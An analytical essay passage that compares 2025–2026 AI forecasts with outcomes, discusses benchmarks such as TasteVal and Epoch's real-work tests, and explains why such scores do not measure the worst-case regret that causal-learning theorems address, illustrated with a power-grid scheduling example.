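Most forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 were too low. If the passive-data argument were a good guide to the near future, they should have been too high. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compared several groups' predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

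| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

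The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the time it takes a test score to rise from 2% to 4% is later enough for a rise from 10% to 20%, not just from 10% to 12%.

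These outcomes are strong evidence against the prediction that AI would stall before 2026 for lack of causal knowledge, but weaker evidence against a ceiling at some higher level of capability. The forecasting errors are also not independent, because a single fast trend can make dozens of forecasts too low at once.

Mathematics is an odd test of the ceiling. The rules of a formal proof system are completely known, so an AI system has almost no world to model and the difficulty lies in the search. Success there is weak evidence about environments whose rules nobody has written down. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A believer in the ceiling might predict fast progress in mathematics and slow change in the economy, but the same pattern would appear if companies take years to adopt a new technology, so it doesn't favour the ceiling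 by much.

Task length is more directly relevant to the theorem, because competence at longer goals requires a more accurate model. But hours of human work are only loosely related to the number of steps in a goal, and a system that can check its work and retry may need less foresight than the theorem assumes.

### Choosing experiments

A system that can experiment will still learn slowly if it chooses its experiments badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting training data for a language model and making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment but writes no code. A fixed second model carries out the experiment, and the first model reads the report and decides what to try next. Each attempt has 40 hours of computation on a single H100 chip.

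For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt was the standard for that task. The *compute multiplier* is the computation the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computation the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the experts, regardless of how much computation they used, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have therefore improved much more in how fast they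 match an expert's result than in how far they exceed it.

This is direct evidence about the step missing from the passive-data argument. Each experiment changes something and records the result, and the models got more from a limited number of changes than the experts did. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, and a model can raise a score by finding a change that works without understanding why.

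The AI Futures Model estimates when AI will surpass people at everything, based partly on how fast AI improves at research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution, which depends on the trend continuing and on their tasks being representative of research at leading companies.

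### Falling short at ordinary research work

Other tests show a larger gap between AI and people. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models scored 65% on average. They think standard benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for them. Real tasks also require a worker to gather the context first.

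*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

These findings are compatible with TasteVal. TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score for tracking its progress, while much of Epoch's work is deciding what is worth finding out. Jaffe and Sherburn include the choice of problems in their definition of research taste, but they measure only the design and interpretation of experiments.

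Freelance work falls in between, since the client specifies the job but the worker has no automatic score to go by. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard when the test first appeared. A later model, Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8%.

Failing at such work does not show that a system lacks a causal model. It may accurately model how its actions affect a chart but misjudge what readers will find important, or it may have the relevant knowledge but plan badly.

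### Why none of these scores measures worst-case regret

The theorems draw conclusions from an agent's worst performance, across a specified set of shifts or goals, relative to the best possible policy. None of the published measurements has that form:

| Measurement | Standard of comparison | How it combines results |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Correct answers | Share of a fixed set of problems |
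| TasteVal | Best of at least two human attempts | Average over eight tasks |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | What Epoch expects of employees | Average over tasks |
| Freelance projects | A paid professional's work | Share of projects |

The standard of comparison matters because people are not optimal. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks so that the best achievable score is far above what experts reach. A model that beats the experts on these tasks may still have large regret.

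Averages can also hide failures. TasteVal uses a geometric mean, so a model with a multiplier of 8 on half the tasks and 0.66 on the other half would score 2.3 overall, despite doing worse than the expert on half the tasks. In the theorems, those weak tasks would determine the result.

More testing would help only up to a point. If a system fails badly under one shift in a thousand, a test of 100 random shifts will miss the failure about 90% of the time. Searching deliberately for failures, as the adversary did in the maze experiments, is more efficient, but if the search finds a regret of 0.3, we know only that the worst case is at least 0.3.

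New sets of benchmark problems also usually change several mechanisms at once, and nobody records which causal relations stayed the same. When a score falls, the test cannot show whether the system had the wrong causal model, did not notice the change, or met an unfamiliar combination of familiar things.

### What a forecast would have to specify

A forecast based on the theorems would have to say which variables matter, how they may change, what data the system has, and how much regret its users will tolerate. Suppose someone predicts that AI will not be able to schedule power plants reliably, because it has learned only from records. That prediction is too vague to follow from any theorem. A more precise version might look like this:

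| Part of the forecast | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The power system | Demand, prices, wind, plants and lines in one regional grid |
| Shifts | New situations | The loss of any one plant or line, or a change in price of up to 50%, each announced to the system |
| Data | Passive data | Ten years of operating records and an accurate simulator of the lines |
| Tolerated regret | Reliable | Costs at most 2% above the best possible schedule under every listed shift |

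No training method can guarantee a schedule within 2% of the best if two models of the grid fit all the data and no single schedule meets that target in both. Prices may create this problem. In the records, high prices and high demand tend to occur together, because demand pushes prices up. A model in which customers cut their use sharply when prices rise and one in which they barely react might both fit the records but have very different best schedules. The power company could find out how customers react by charging randomly chosen households different prices for a few months.

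An impossibility result of this kind supports a forecast only until someone collects the missing data. A forecaster who expects the limit to last must also expect the experiment to stay too expensive, slow or dangerous to run, which is a judgement about people and institutions as much as about AI.

If the data determine a good schedule under every listed shift, the theorems rule out one obstacle to success, but they do not show that any system will succeed. Developers may still lack a training method that finds the schedule, or the computing power to run it. To predict when a system will succeed, a forecaster would need estimates of how fast training methods and computing power are improving, which the theorems do not provide.

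Demonstrated reliability supports a firmer inference. If a system had kept costs within 2% of the best under every listed shift, including the price changes, its behaviour would contain at least some information about how customers respond to prices. A forecaster could expect that information to help with other decisions about the same grid, such as where to build the next line, but would have no basis for predicting how the system would manage a water supply.
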